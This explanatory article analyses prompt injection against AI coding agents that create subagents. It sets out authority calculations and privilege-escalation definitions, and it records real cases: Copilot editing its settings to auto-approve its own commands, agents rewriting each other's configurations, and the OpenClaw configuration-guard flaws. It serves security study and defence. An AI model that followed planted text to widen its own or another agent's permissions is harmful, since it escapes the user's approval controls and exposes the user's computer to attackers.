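# Prompt injection that gives AI agents or their subagents dangerous tools

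## Orchestrators, workers, tools and approvals

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on their results. Many agents can also create subagents and give each one part of a task and its own tools. An attacker can exploit this ability through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them. If the planted instructions influence which subagents an agent creates, the attacker can gain access to a command line, a network connection or the ability to write files on a computer whose owner never meant to allow it.

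An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task and creates other agents to do the parts. Each agent it creates is a worker, which vendors call a subagent. The arrangement is most familiar from coding agents, which read, write and run software for a programmer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer it, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, noted in March 2026 that coding agents widely supported it.

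### From the model to the computer

According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, a language model never runs anything by itself. It emits a structured request, which ordinary code carries out. The program around the model, called the harness, builds the context (the text the model reads at each step), runs the tool calls and applies the permissions.

The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as "read file" and the file's location. The harness checks that its permissions allow the call, performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, usually because it has produced its final answer. The model receives each tool's description and results,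 but never its code. A few tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, where the model may do several searches before the harness receives any record of them.

The result of each tool call goes into the same conversation as the user's request. If the agent opens a file that a stranger wrote, the model reads the stranger's words before it chooses its next step.

An agent's tool set is the set of tools that its harness lets it call. In OpenAI's documented interface, the application usually sends a list of tools with each request, giving each tool's name, description and argument specification. The application can send a different list with the next request, or keep the list and restrict the model to a subset of it. The tool set therefore belongs to the agent and its harness, so the same model may be able only to read text in one conversation but run installers in another.

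Tools differ greatly in how much they let an agent do. A file-reading tool can only read files, whereas a shell tool can do nearly everything other tools can. It passes whole command lines to the operating system, and one command line can copy a file, overwrite it, send it to a remote server or install a program. The agent can also write a script and run it. Unless something else limits the commands, they have the same access as the user's account.

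A list of tool names can hide what a worker is able to do. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic gives the example of a worker that has all its usual tools except Write and Edit, but still has Bash, a shell. A second example allows only Bash and three tools for reading and searching, and Anthropic describes that worker as unable to edit or write files. The worker lacks the Write and Edit tools, but it can still write a file with a Bash command unless a separate rule or boundary prevents it. Anthropic documents such rules, including a script that checks every shell command before it runs and allows only read-only database queries.

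NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, explains a limit of this kind of inspection in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The harness can examine a command before it starts, but if the command launches another program, the harness can't monitor or control what that program does. Attackers commonly exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

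### One spawn call

An orchestrator creates a worker by means of a tool call like any other, the spawn call. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, a study of security in networks of agents, give the step a formal description. An agent that has the capability to spawn creates a child *b*, and *b* starts out with a role ρ(*b*), a set of capabilities, a rule for how much of its parent's memory it receives, and a lifespan. A mapping τ assigns to each role the tools, skills and outside services that go with it. A correct harness then keeps

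Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)),

which means that the worker can reach nothing beyond what its role allows. The tools of the agent that created *b* do not appear in this condition. Whoever chooses the role chooses the tools, within whatever roles exist.

In Claude Code, the model spawns a worker by calling a tool named Agent. According to Anthropic, the model decides when to delegate based on the user's request, the descriptions of the available worker types and the current context, which by then may include files and web pages. In the call, the model names a worker type, writes a task text and can add a few settings, such as which model the worker should run on. The worker type determines which tools the worker gets, because each type has a definition that may list allowed or forbidden tools. If the definition has no such list, the worker receives the main conversation's tools except for a few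 that the harness withholds, including the tool for asking the user questions. In another design, the orchestrator could list the worker's tools in the call itself.

Next the harness builds a new context for the worker. An ordinary worker in Claude Code starts with the instructions from its own definition, some details about the computer and the working folder, and the task text. Most types also load the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. Ordinary workers don't receive the conversation between the user and the orchestrator, or the files the orchestrator has read, so their information about what the user wants comes mainly from the orchestrator. The exception is what Anthropic calls a fork, a worker that starts with a copy of the entire conversation and the same tools as its parent.

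The worker then runs its own loop of tool calls, by default in the background while the user carries on. A large part of a worker's appeal is that its intermediate results stay in its own context, so it can go through thousands of lines of test output and return a paragraph. It may also create workers of its own, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. In Codex, the default is one layer, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

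When the worker finishes, its report enters the orchestrator's context as the result of the spawn call. Anthropic acknowledges that the report can carry instructions from a file or web page that no person has looked at. Claude Code adds a header stating that nothing in the report has the user's authority, and it scans the text for passages that imitate the harness's messages. The scan disarms or flags these imitations without deleting anything, and Anthropic says the scan does not check whether the content is malicious.

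### Who controls which setting

The developer, the user and the model each shape what a worker can do. The developer builds the harness or defines a worker type. The user runs the session, sometimes under rules set by an employer's administrators. The model makes its choices during the work. The table shows what each controls in Claude Code and in Codex. The Codex entries follow OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026.

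| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built-in worker types; for a custom type, its instructions, model, allowed or forbidden tools, permission mode and connections to outside tool servers | Built-in worker types; for a custom type, its instructions, model, sandbox mode and connections to outside tool servers |
| User | Permission mode of the session; rules that allow or forbid actions; answers to approval prompts; limits on the number and depth of workers | Whether any workers start at all; sandbox and approval policy; answers to approval requests; limits on the number and depth of workers |
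| Model | Whether to delegate, to which type, and with what task text | Choice of worker and the task text, once the user has asked for workers |

Claude Code and Codex differ most in who starts the delegation. In Claude Code the model decides when to delegate, whereas OpenAI states that Codex creates workers only when the user explicitly asks. A Claude Code user can require a particular worker type by naming it with a special mention, but the model still writes the task text.

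The boundary between developer and user is not always firm. Claude Code and Codex both read definitions of worker types from a folder inside the project so that a team can share them. A project downloaded from the internet can therefore include its own definitions. Until the user marks the folder as trusted, Claude Code ignores any outside tool servers that such a definition sets up and any scripts it attaches to the worker's actions, but it still runs the worker. The user's settings can also override a definition. If the user puts a Codex session into a permissive mode, Codex applies that mode to new workers even when their own definitions are stricter. Claude Code does much the same with its more permissive modes.

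### Injection and the means of stopping it

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model directly, for example by typing a message into a public chatbot that is meant to override its developer's instructions. Cai and colleagues group this with jailbreaking as a traditional attack, carried over from when models only chatted. The attacker has to be one of the chatbot's users, and the damage depends on what the chatbot can access.

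In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where an agent will come across it and needs no contact with the system. The agent's own user triggers the attack with an innocent request. NVIDIA calls this the primary threat to coding agents and lists places where the text may sit: code repositories, proposed changes, project history, instruction files that coding agents load automatically, and replies from outside tool servers. The harness labels each message with a role, such as user or tool, but the labels alone do not stop a model from following instructions in a tool result.

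Confirmation is a person's approval of a particular action before the harness carries it out. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a usual preset in which Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit anything outside the folder or to use the network. But a programmer who has to approve dozens of routine steps an hour starts approving them without reading, a problem NVIDIA's team calls habituation. The team wants a fresh approval each time an action would break through the system's isolation, and considers one approval that covers many later runs inadequate.

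Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent run tool calls without confirmation. People turn it on to avoid interruptions, or because nobody is at the keyboard, such as when an agent works overnight on a server. In Codex, the user can turn off the prompts but keep the technical limits on what commands can access. A separate option, with the word "dangerously" in its name, removes the prompts and the limits. Both vendors also offer a middle option, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. This takes less of the user's attention, but no person approves the individual actions.

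A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files, programs and networks a process can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that these limits apply to programs started by an agent's commands as well as to the agent's own file operations, so a package installer launched from the shell has the same restrictions as the shell. This addresses the problem NVIDIA's team raised about inspecting commands. By default, Codex can write only within the project folder and temporary directories, and its commands have no network access. A sandbox works even when nobody is watching and the attack goes unrecognised. However, it must allow what the job requires, and many jobs need to download something. NVIDIA also warns that scripts attached to an agent's actions, and the commands that start tool servers, often run outside the sandbox.

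### A downloaded repository

Suppose a user has downloaded a repository and asks a coding agent to set it up. A stranger has planted instructions in one of the repository's files. The agent is an orchestrator that can read files and create workers but has no shell. It can create two types of worker. The "reader" can only read. The "builder" can also write, run shell commands and use the network.

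This division normally makes sense. The orchestrator reads the project's instructions, has a reader find out which libraries the code needs, and has a builder download and install them and run the tests. The builder needs all four of its tools for this, and without the shell it couldn't do what the user asked. Claude Code also lets a worker have tools its creator lacks, because a worker's definition can connect it to an outside tool server that the main conversation cannot use.

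The stranger's text reaches the orchestrator when the orchestrator opens the file, or when a reader opens it and repeats the content in its report. The orchestrator has no permission to run commands, but it can get them run by creating a builder and writing its task. The builder receives that task and a shell, but does not receive the user's original request. A user may review each command the builder tries to run, or a setting may approve them all automatically.

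How much an attacker can do through prompt injection depends on who decides which tools a worker gets and who approves what the worker does with them.

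## What counts as an agent gaining a dangerous tool

In the repository example, none of the orchestrator's own tools looks dangerous, but the orchestrator can have a builder run the stranger's commands. Computer security already has terms for the difference between what a program is allowed to do directly and what it can get done through others.

### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on secure programming, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly. Authority also includes what it can bring about through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a computer's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may talk to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks her to. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file but not permission. He would lose that authority if Alice started refusing, so it depends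 on her behaviour as well as on the permissions. Miller defined the terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

Suppose someone wants to make sure that Bob can never change the file. Checking Bob's current permissions is easy but unsafe, because it misses the route through Alice. Predicting exactly what Bob will do is intractable, because it depends on how every program along the route behaves. Miller therefore recommends calculating upper limits on what Bob could do. The simplest uses only the permissions and assumes that anyone who could pass on a request might do so. If changing the file is outside that limit, Bob can't do it, leaving aside covert channels. This limit is easy to calculate but often too high, so a policy based on it forbids many harmless arrangements.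 Knowing how some of the programs behave can lower it.

When estimating an AI agent's authority, it is hard to know which components' behaviour to rely on. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that a calculation from permissions alone treats every program as hostile, even those written to enforce security. A rule in the harness can lower the estimate because the harness is ordinary code and a developer can inspect its checks. The orchestrator's habit of refusing suspicious requests can't lower it, because the orchestrator is a model and may follow instructions in a stranger's text that it has read.

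### Calculating an agent's authority

Let P(*a*) be the tool set of agent *a*, and let *a* → *b* mean that *a* can create *b* or call it. The authority of *a* is its own tools together with the tools of every agent it can reach by following one or more arrows:

Auth(*a*) = P(*a*) ∪ ⋃ { P(*b*) : *a* → … → *b* }.

Cai and colleagues use a similar relation, in which *b* is a descendant of *a* if a chain of spawn calls leads from *a* to *b*. The formula above also includes workers that *a* could create but hasn't, and existing agents that it could call. For the repository example it gives:

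| Agent | Permitted tools | Agents it can create | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | read, spawn | reader, builder | read, spawn, write, shell, network |
| Reader | read | none | read |
| Builder | read, write, shell, network | none | read, write, shell, network |

The orchestrator is permitted to use two tools, read and spawn, but has authority over five. Even before the stranger writes anything, it can reach write, shell and network through the builders it creates. Removing the builder type would limit the orchestrator's authority to read and spawn, but it could then no longer set up the project. If builders could create a worker that publishes software packages, the orchestrator's authority would also include publishing, even though publishing is two steps away.

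The reader's row understates the reader's influence. The reader's report enters the orchestrator's context, and if the orchestrator acts on the report, the reader has helped cause whatever follows. Miller's concept of authority would include this influence, just as it includes Bob's messages to Alice. However, adding an arrow from every worker back to its creator would give nearly all the agents the same authority, and the calculation would no longer show how they differ.

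*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, avoids this problem by using two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. Before an agent uses a tool, the system should check the delegation graph for whether the agent has the authority, and the provenance graph for whether the text that prompted the action came from a source allowed to request it. The formula for Auth(*a*) describes the delegation graph, while the path of the stranger's text from the file to the reader to the orchestrator belongs in the provenance graph.

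The formula also needs an accurate account of what each tool can do. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) sorted the effects of one coding agent's tools into ten classes. Removing every tool named for an effect still left five of the ten reachable through the shell. This is one author's count for one agent, but it is consistent with Anthropic's example of a worker that has lost its Write tool but kept Bash. A shell in P(*a*) should therefore also count as write access, and as network access unless a sandbox blocks it.

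In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and worked out which participants could bring about each one in 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. OpenCode has a Plan configuration, in which the main agent may not use the ordinary file-editing tools, and a Build configuration without that restriction. Both could reach the same 537 outcomes, because the Plan agent still has a shell and can delegate to workers that edit files. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and only 76 outcomes remained reachable.

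OpenCode's result does not isolate the effect of delegation, because the Plan agent could reach those outcomes with its own shell. In the repository example, delegation is the only way to reach the outcome. The numbers also describe what the rules make possible, not how often an agent does it. In Codex, removing the approval step increased the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it raised the share that the main agent could reach alone from 53% to 100%. This is one reason to treat a missing confirmation as a separate fault.

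### Privilege escalation and a narrower definition

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation by what the user's request needs. For a request *q*, let T*q* be the minimal set of actions required to fulfil it. Their Definition 4 holds that an agent has escalated its privileges if, at any step, it takes an action τ with

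τ ∉ T*q*.

An action is either a tool call (an agent, a tool and its arguments) or a message from one agent to another, including its text. Because the arguments count as part of the action, using the right tool on the wrong file falls outside T*q*. The definition relies on an imagined oracle that knows the minimal set. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that defenders often don't know it in advance, so the access-control system they build on this definition has to approximate T*q* with general rules. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, which leaves out ordinary mistakes.

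In the repository example, T*q* might contain reading the instructions, creating a builder, sending it a list of libraries, and running the installer and the tests. If the stranger's text adds a command to the builder's task, the message that gives the builder that command and the extra shell call the builder makes to run it are both outside T*q*.

Definition 4 also covers attacks in which no agent gains a tool. In one of the paper's experiments, a homeowner asks an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Planted text in the message substitutes the attacker's ID. The agent calls the expected tools in the expected order but gives the attacker access. Definition 4 counts this as privilege escalation, even though the agent had the door tool all along. The formal model behind the definition can classify a spawn call as unnecessary, but it cannot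 represent the new agent or its tools. Its state records each agent's context, pending actions and replies, while the agents and their tool sets stay fixed.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, instead call an action an authorisation violation if the system's policy would deny it. A harness can check this before the action runs, which it can't do with an oracle's list. But the result depends on how good the policy is. If the policy lets the orchestrator create builders, creating one for the stranger isn't a violation.

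Gaining a dangerous tool is narrower than departing from T*q*, and it doesn't depend on the policy being well written. Suppose agent *a* is the first to follow the planted text. A gain occurs if, as a result, some agent *c*, possibly *a* itself at a later time, has a tool *x* available for the attacker's task. The tool must be one that *a* could not call when it began following the text and that the user had not granted for such a task. The dangerous tools are mainly a shell, network access and write access, but a tool that unlocks a door also counts.

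The condition about the user's grant has the same weakness as T*q*, because nobody can determine it with certainty from the system's settings. The authority calculation doesn't have this weakness and can identify in advance which tools an attack could bring in through other agents, but it can't establish that an attack has happened.

### Three forms

**Widening its own permissions.** Here *c* and *a* are the same agent. For example, an agent that is allowed to write files might change a settings file that controls its own permissions. The formula for authority uses the current tool sets, so it misses this case unless P(*a*) includes the tools that *a* could give itself. Miller deals with the same problem by examining a system's update rules, which govern who may change permissions.

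**Creating a stronger worker.** An agent without permission for an action configures and launches another agent to take it, as in the repository example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, describes this pattern and notes that it can happen only in systems that let agents create agents.

In the programming systems Miller describes, a creator can give a new object only the access the creator already has. Attenuation applies the same rule to workers. A harness that follows it would not let the orchestrator create a builder with a shell. But in the example, the harness looks up the builder type and supplies its tools, including the shell. The orchestrator needs only permission to make the spawn call, which gives access to every tool the harness will supply.

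**Calling a stronger agent.** The agent *c* already exists and has its tools for a legitimate reason. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. One agent could only search the web, while another could unlock the front door through a smart lock. The researchers gave the search agent hidden hostile instructions. It then sent a request to open the door, and the lock agent opened it. They report that text planted in a search result can also cause a search agent without hostile instructions to send the request, and that proof-of-concept attacks worked on two other frameworks. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often real systems are vulnerable to it.

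An administrator can find the lock agent by listing the running agents. A builder is harder to find because it doesn't exist until the orchestrator creates it, so an administrator who checks at the start of the session would see one agent with two modest tools.

### Misuse, spread and rank

If the agent that follows the planted text already has the dangerous tool, the attack is misuse rather than gain. For example, an injected builder agent that uses its existing file access to delete the user's files hasn't gained a tool, however much damage it does. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent security, distinguishes an agent that uses its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal from one that acquires or exercises permissions its task doesn't require. The second category includes both gain and misuse, since an agent can exercise an unnecessary permission that it has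 had from the start.

The distinction between misusing a tool and gaining one affects the remedy. Removing an agent's shell prevents the agent from misusing it, but the agent can still gain access to a shell if it can create a worker that has one.

Injected text can also spread without any agent gaining a tool. If one reader repeats the text in its report and a second reader follows it, the attacker influences two agents that can still only read. Takashita mentions earlier work in which a prompt copied itself between agents like a computer worm. Spread counts as a gain only when the text gets a more powerful agent to act for the attacker.

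*When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses the phrase "instruction privilege escalation" in another sense. Harnesses give messages different ranks, and a user's message normally ranks above a tool result. The escalation occurs when a harness gives text a higher rank than its origin justifies. Delegation can cause this because the harness presents the delegated task to the worker as a message from the user. The worker is then more likely to obey the text, but its tools are the same as before. In an attack on the repository, the stranger's text could both gain rank through delegation and reach a builder that has a shell.

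### The confused deputy

Researchers often describe such attacks with the term "confused deputy," from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler the right to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

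Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority to write the user's output and the company's authority to write the statistics. When it tried to open a file, it could not specify which authority to use. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two ways of copying a file in Unix. The command `cp` receives file names, so it needs access to every file the user might name. If the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, the command needs access only to those files.

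The comparison fits the repository attack in several respects. The builder works for the user, but its task may include the stranger's commands. It runs the user's and the stranger's commands with the same shell, and a shell command doesn't record whose request it serves. The harness checks whether the builder may use a shell and correctly finds that it may, much as Tymshare's operating system did in its own check. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a version of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the human user's authority.

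It fits less well on the question of who lacks the right to a resource. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the formal condition that the user has no right to the resource but the agent does. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary when only the agent may read the personnel database. The repository example doesn't meet this condition, because the user owns the computer and may run any command on it. The stranger lacks that right but never asked the harness for anything.

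A larger difference is that in Hardy's story, Tymshare's staff decided what the compiler could do, and the compiler did not control anyone else's powers, whereas an orchestrator chooses who gets which powers. One run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. A user asked for an automated backup system, and one of the orchestrator's four workers was pursuing an attacker's goal. The orchestrator consulted two workers, then gave one a read-only role and gave the other, which had returned risky advice, permission to write files and run commands. A single run with one model does not show how often this happens.

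This also weakens Hardy's solution. Capabilities help a compiler that can distinguish the output file from the statistics file. An orchestrator that has adopted the stranger's goal will deliberately give the shell to the stranger's task, even if the authority is labelled correctly. Capabilities still help by limiting the authority the orchestrator can pass on.

### Borderline cases

**A parent with a shell passes it to a worker.** If the parent is the first to follow the planted text, this is misuse, because the parent could have run the commands itself and the worker adds nothing to Auth(*a*). Chen and colleagues call this authority replication and can measure it by scoring each participant on every outcome, giving 1 if it can act alone and ½ if it needs one other participant, and averaging over all 599 outcomes. When Codex asks the user for approval, the main agent can reach 318 outcomes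 alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2)/599 ≈ 0.76. A worker it creates gets the same score.

The number of copies can still matter. Takashita calculates that if each agent tries to create *b* more, the number of agents can keep growing once the harness approves more than 1/*b* of the attempts, unless a fixed budget stops it. The worker may also be the first agent to follow the planted text, if the text is in a file that its parent never opened. That is also misuse, though the attacker could not have used a shell through this worker if its parent had passed on fewer tools.

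**The user allowed builders in advance.** Whether the attack counts as a gain depends on what the user allowed builders to do. If the user let the orchestrator create them to install libraries, they didn't agree to let a stranger run shell commands, so the attack still counts. But a user who knowingly allowed builders for any task the orchestrator might write has effectively given the orchestrator a shell. The harm then comes from an authorised action, which Bhattarai and Vu treat as a separate problem, as when a person with the right to send email sends something harmful.

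In practice the two users may have identical settings, because a rule that names a worker type doesn't record why the user allowed it. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) examines the related question of whether the information available when a single call is approved covers everything that call will set off. Its examples include package managers such as npm and Cargo, because installing one package can start further actions that the user never saw listed.

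**Two workers that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together.** Suppose one worker can read private files but has no network access, and another has network access but can't read the files. Ji and colleagues describe the same arrangement in phone apps, where one app reads a user's email credentials and another sends them over the internet. If planted text steers the file-reading worker, and the orchestrator passes its report to the networked worker, the attacker gains network access through a stronger agent, although that agent is stronger only in the one respect the attacker needs. Finding such cases in advance requires checking the orchestrator's authority for dangerous combinations of tools as well as dangerous single tools.

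Requiring two participants is an old safeguard, which Chen and colleagues count as a separation of authority. For example, a bank may have one employee request a payment and another approve it, which protects the bank because the second employee can refuse. Two AI agents that both act on the same untrusted text don't provide an independent check.

**A tool the worker already has can become dangerous once the worker reads secret data.** *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a user asking an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator having a worker do the formatting. If the worker can also fetch web pages, the risk is minor while it holds only public text. Once it has the contract, it could use the same tools to send passages to whoever runs a website, by putting them in the address of a page it requests from that site.

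Bhattarai and Vu attribute the danger to the combination of untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world, which they call the "Lethal Trifecta". If planted text leads this worker to leak the contract, the worker has misused a tool it already had. If the text instead reaches an orchestrator that has the contract but no web access, and the orchestrator gives this worker the contract to send out, the attacker has gained a tool. Neither danger is visible from a list of tools unless the list also records what each agent can read.

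## Agents that change their own permissions or another agent's

Many coding agents' harnesses load at least some of the agent's permissions from a settings file in the project folder. An agent that can edit this file can give itself tools it lacks, or turn off the confirmation for tools it already has. So an agent that can't run commands, and can edit only the files in that folder, may still be able to give itself the ability to run commands.

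### How write access becomes the power to grant

The harness checks every tool call against its current settings. Suppose those settings come from a file in the project folder, where the harness lets the agent edit files without asking the user. If planted text leads the model to edit the settings, the harness allows the edit, loads the new settings and applies them to the next call. The harness follows its own rules throughout, but its design is flawed because it treats the file's contents as the user's decision, although the model may have written them.

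Auth(*a*) needs an extra condition to cover this route. Let G(*b*) be all the tools that the harness of agent *b* would supply under any settings the file could hold. Then

Auth(*a*) ⊇ G(*b*) whenever *a* can write the settings of *b*.

If *a* and *b* are the same agent, that agent can widen its own permissions. If they are different agents, *a* can widen the permissions of *b* even though *a* can't create or call *b*. A defender can prevent *a* from writing the file, or can shrink G(*b*) by defining some settings in a place the file can't override.

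In the repository example, suppose the orchestrator could also create an "editor", a worker that can read and write project files but has no shell. Its tool list would show only read and write, but if the project folder also holds the settings for the user's agents, an editor that follows the stranger's text could change those settings to give one of the agents a shell.

### The GitHub Copilot settings case

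GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant with an agent mode that works inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that planted text could make Copilot turn off its own confirmations. He described the flaw in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

VS Code had an experimental setting that auto-approved every tool, which let Copilot run shell commands and browse the web without asking the user. Microsoft shipped the setting in the ordinary version of the editor, and a settings file inside the project folder could turn it on.

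Copilot could create and change files in the project without approval. It also wrote its edits to disk at once, whereas many other editors first show the changes for the developer to accept. Letting a coding agent edit project files makes sense by itself because that is its main job, and so does storing settings with a project, because a team can then share them. Together, these choices let Copilot change the rules for its own approvals, and the change took effect immediately, in the same session in which it had read the planted text.

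Rehberger put his instructions in a source code file because that was easiest to test. He notes that a web page, a GitHub issue or a reply from a tool server could also contain them. When the developer asked Copilot about the file, Copilot changed the setting and ran a command that opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. In another demonstration, the hijacked agent connected the computer to a server that could control it remotely. Rehberger doesn't report how often the attack succeeded. A version with invisible text worked several times but was unreliable, and models often refused it.

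Copilot already had a terminal tool, but because it changed its own permissions, its commands ran without the user's confirmation. The case therefore combines the two faults. On Chen and colleagues' scale, such an outcome would rise from ½ to 1.

Rehberger identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), links to his post, which confirms the number. The record dates from 12 August 2025 and rates the severity 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger demonstrated the attack in the VS Code editor, which is a different program. Someone who relied on the record alone could conclude that VS Code never had the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment on 13 August and recorded no exploitation.

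Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in its August security update. Rehberger credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security with reporting the same flaw, and says that Ari Marzuk seems to have found it too.

Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) describes further changes Microsoft made in the editor's September release. The agent now has to ask before it edits certain sensitive files. By default these include files in common system folders, files outside the project, and dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold programs' settings. Microsoft also renamed the setting that auto-approves everything and did not carry over the old values, so anyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. A warning now appears the first time the setting would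 take effect. Microsoft said it changed the setting because users had been enabling it without enough thought, some because they wrongly believed they needed it to auto-approve terminal commands. The warning could also alert users who never chose the setting.

In November 2025 Microsoft fixed another flaw in Copilot and VS Code, CVE-2025-64660. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes it as improper access control that let an attacker run code, with a severity of 8. The account of how it relates to the earlier flaw comes from a researcher, not Microsoft. He reported in a post of 27 November, which appears in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, that he had bypassed the earlier fix and that Microsoft had now closed the gap under the new number.

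### One agent edits another's configuration

Many developers use two or more coding agents on the same code, for instance to have one review what another wrote. After Rehberger's disclosures, some vendors began to require approval before an agent could change its own settings. His *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, September 2025) showed that this requirement doesn't protect other agents' settings.

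In Rehberger's demonstration, planted text steers Copilot into editing the configuration of Anthropic's Claude Code. When the developer next uses Claude Code, its harness loads the altered configuration and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could in turn loosen Copilot's settings, so that each agent removes the other's limits. Rehberger calls this "freeing" the other agent.

Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, noted that sensible agents had by then locked down their own settings, but that agents running in the same environment could still change each other's. If three agents share a folder and each has one settings file, there are nine combinations of an agent and a file it might edit. Preventing each agent from editing its own file blocks three of the nine. With five agents, it blocks five of 25.

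It is unclear how much Microsoft's September changes had already helped. Two weeks before Willison's note, Microsoft announced that Copilot would ask before editing dotfiles, but Rehberger wrote that it could still write to other agents' settings, several of which are stored in dotfiles or in folders whose names start with a dot. He doesn't say which version he tested. He reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but told him it might improve its protections. The fault is also hard to assign to a single vendor, because Copilot edited a file in a folder where it was allowed to work and Claude Code loaded its settings from the usual place.

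Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tried the same idea with Claude Code and Codex on Linux. When he asked either agent to weaken its own settings, it generally refused or its sandbox stopped it, but each agent was willing to weaken the other's settings. The refusals came from the models' judgement and depended on how much of the plan a model could recognise from its context. Kaplan doesn't say how many attempts he made, so his results show that the attack was possible in both directions in March 2026, but not how reliable it was.

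Codex ran in a sandbox that protected Codex's own configuration but left the rest of the project writable. The sandbox enforced this boundary correctly, but the writable part included Claude Code's settings, which it treated like any other project file. An attacker could therefore use Codex to change those settings without escaping the sandbox, and Claude Code would later load them under different rules.

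Kaplan compares this with an older attack on PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. PowerShell runs a profile script whenever it starts, with whatever rights it has then. An attacker with few rights can change the script and wait for someone to start PowerShell as an administrator. A change to an agent's settings file can likewise take effect later, perhaps when an automated job starts the agent with looser limits. The delay also makes the attack harder to trace, because the first session shows only a file edit and the session that runs the harmful commands may not contain any planted text.

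### The OpenClaw configuration flaws

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, gives the model a built-in tool for changing the configuration of the gateway, the central program through which OpenClaw runs. A guard is supposed to reject changes to settings reserved for the operator, the person who runs the system. In April 2026 the developers disclosed that the guard had left many of these settings unprotected.

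The official records contradict the security vendor PointGuard AI, whose *OpenClaw Flaws Let Prompt Injections Hijack Agent Configs (CVE-2026-35650)* links this disclosure to CVE-2026-35650 and CVE-2026-41361. MITRE's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.22* (2026) describes CVE-2026-35650 as inconsistent checking of environment variables, which are values passed to a program at startup that can change its behavior. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41361 Detail* (2026), CVE-2026-41361 arose because a guard against requests to internal network addresses overlooked four address ranges. Neither record mentions a model changing its own permissions, and OpenClaw fixed both flaws in versions earlier than the one PointGuard names.

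The configuration flaw is CVE-2026-45001. That number dates from 8 May, eleven days after the disclosure date PointGuard gives. The table lists these three flaws and a fourth that followed, with the severity of each under CVSS version 4.

| Record | Fault | Fixed in version | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35650 | Inconsistent checks on environment variables | 2026.3.22 | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-41361 | Network guard missed four address ranges | 2026.3.28 | 5.1 |
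| CVE-2026-45001 | Configuration guard left operator settings open to the model | 2026.4.20 | 6.0 |
| CVE-2026-45006 | Configuration guard still relied on an incomplete list | 2026.4.23 | 7.7 |

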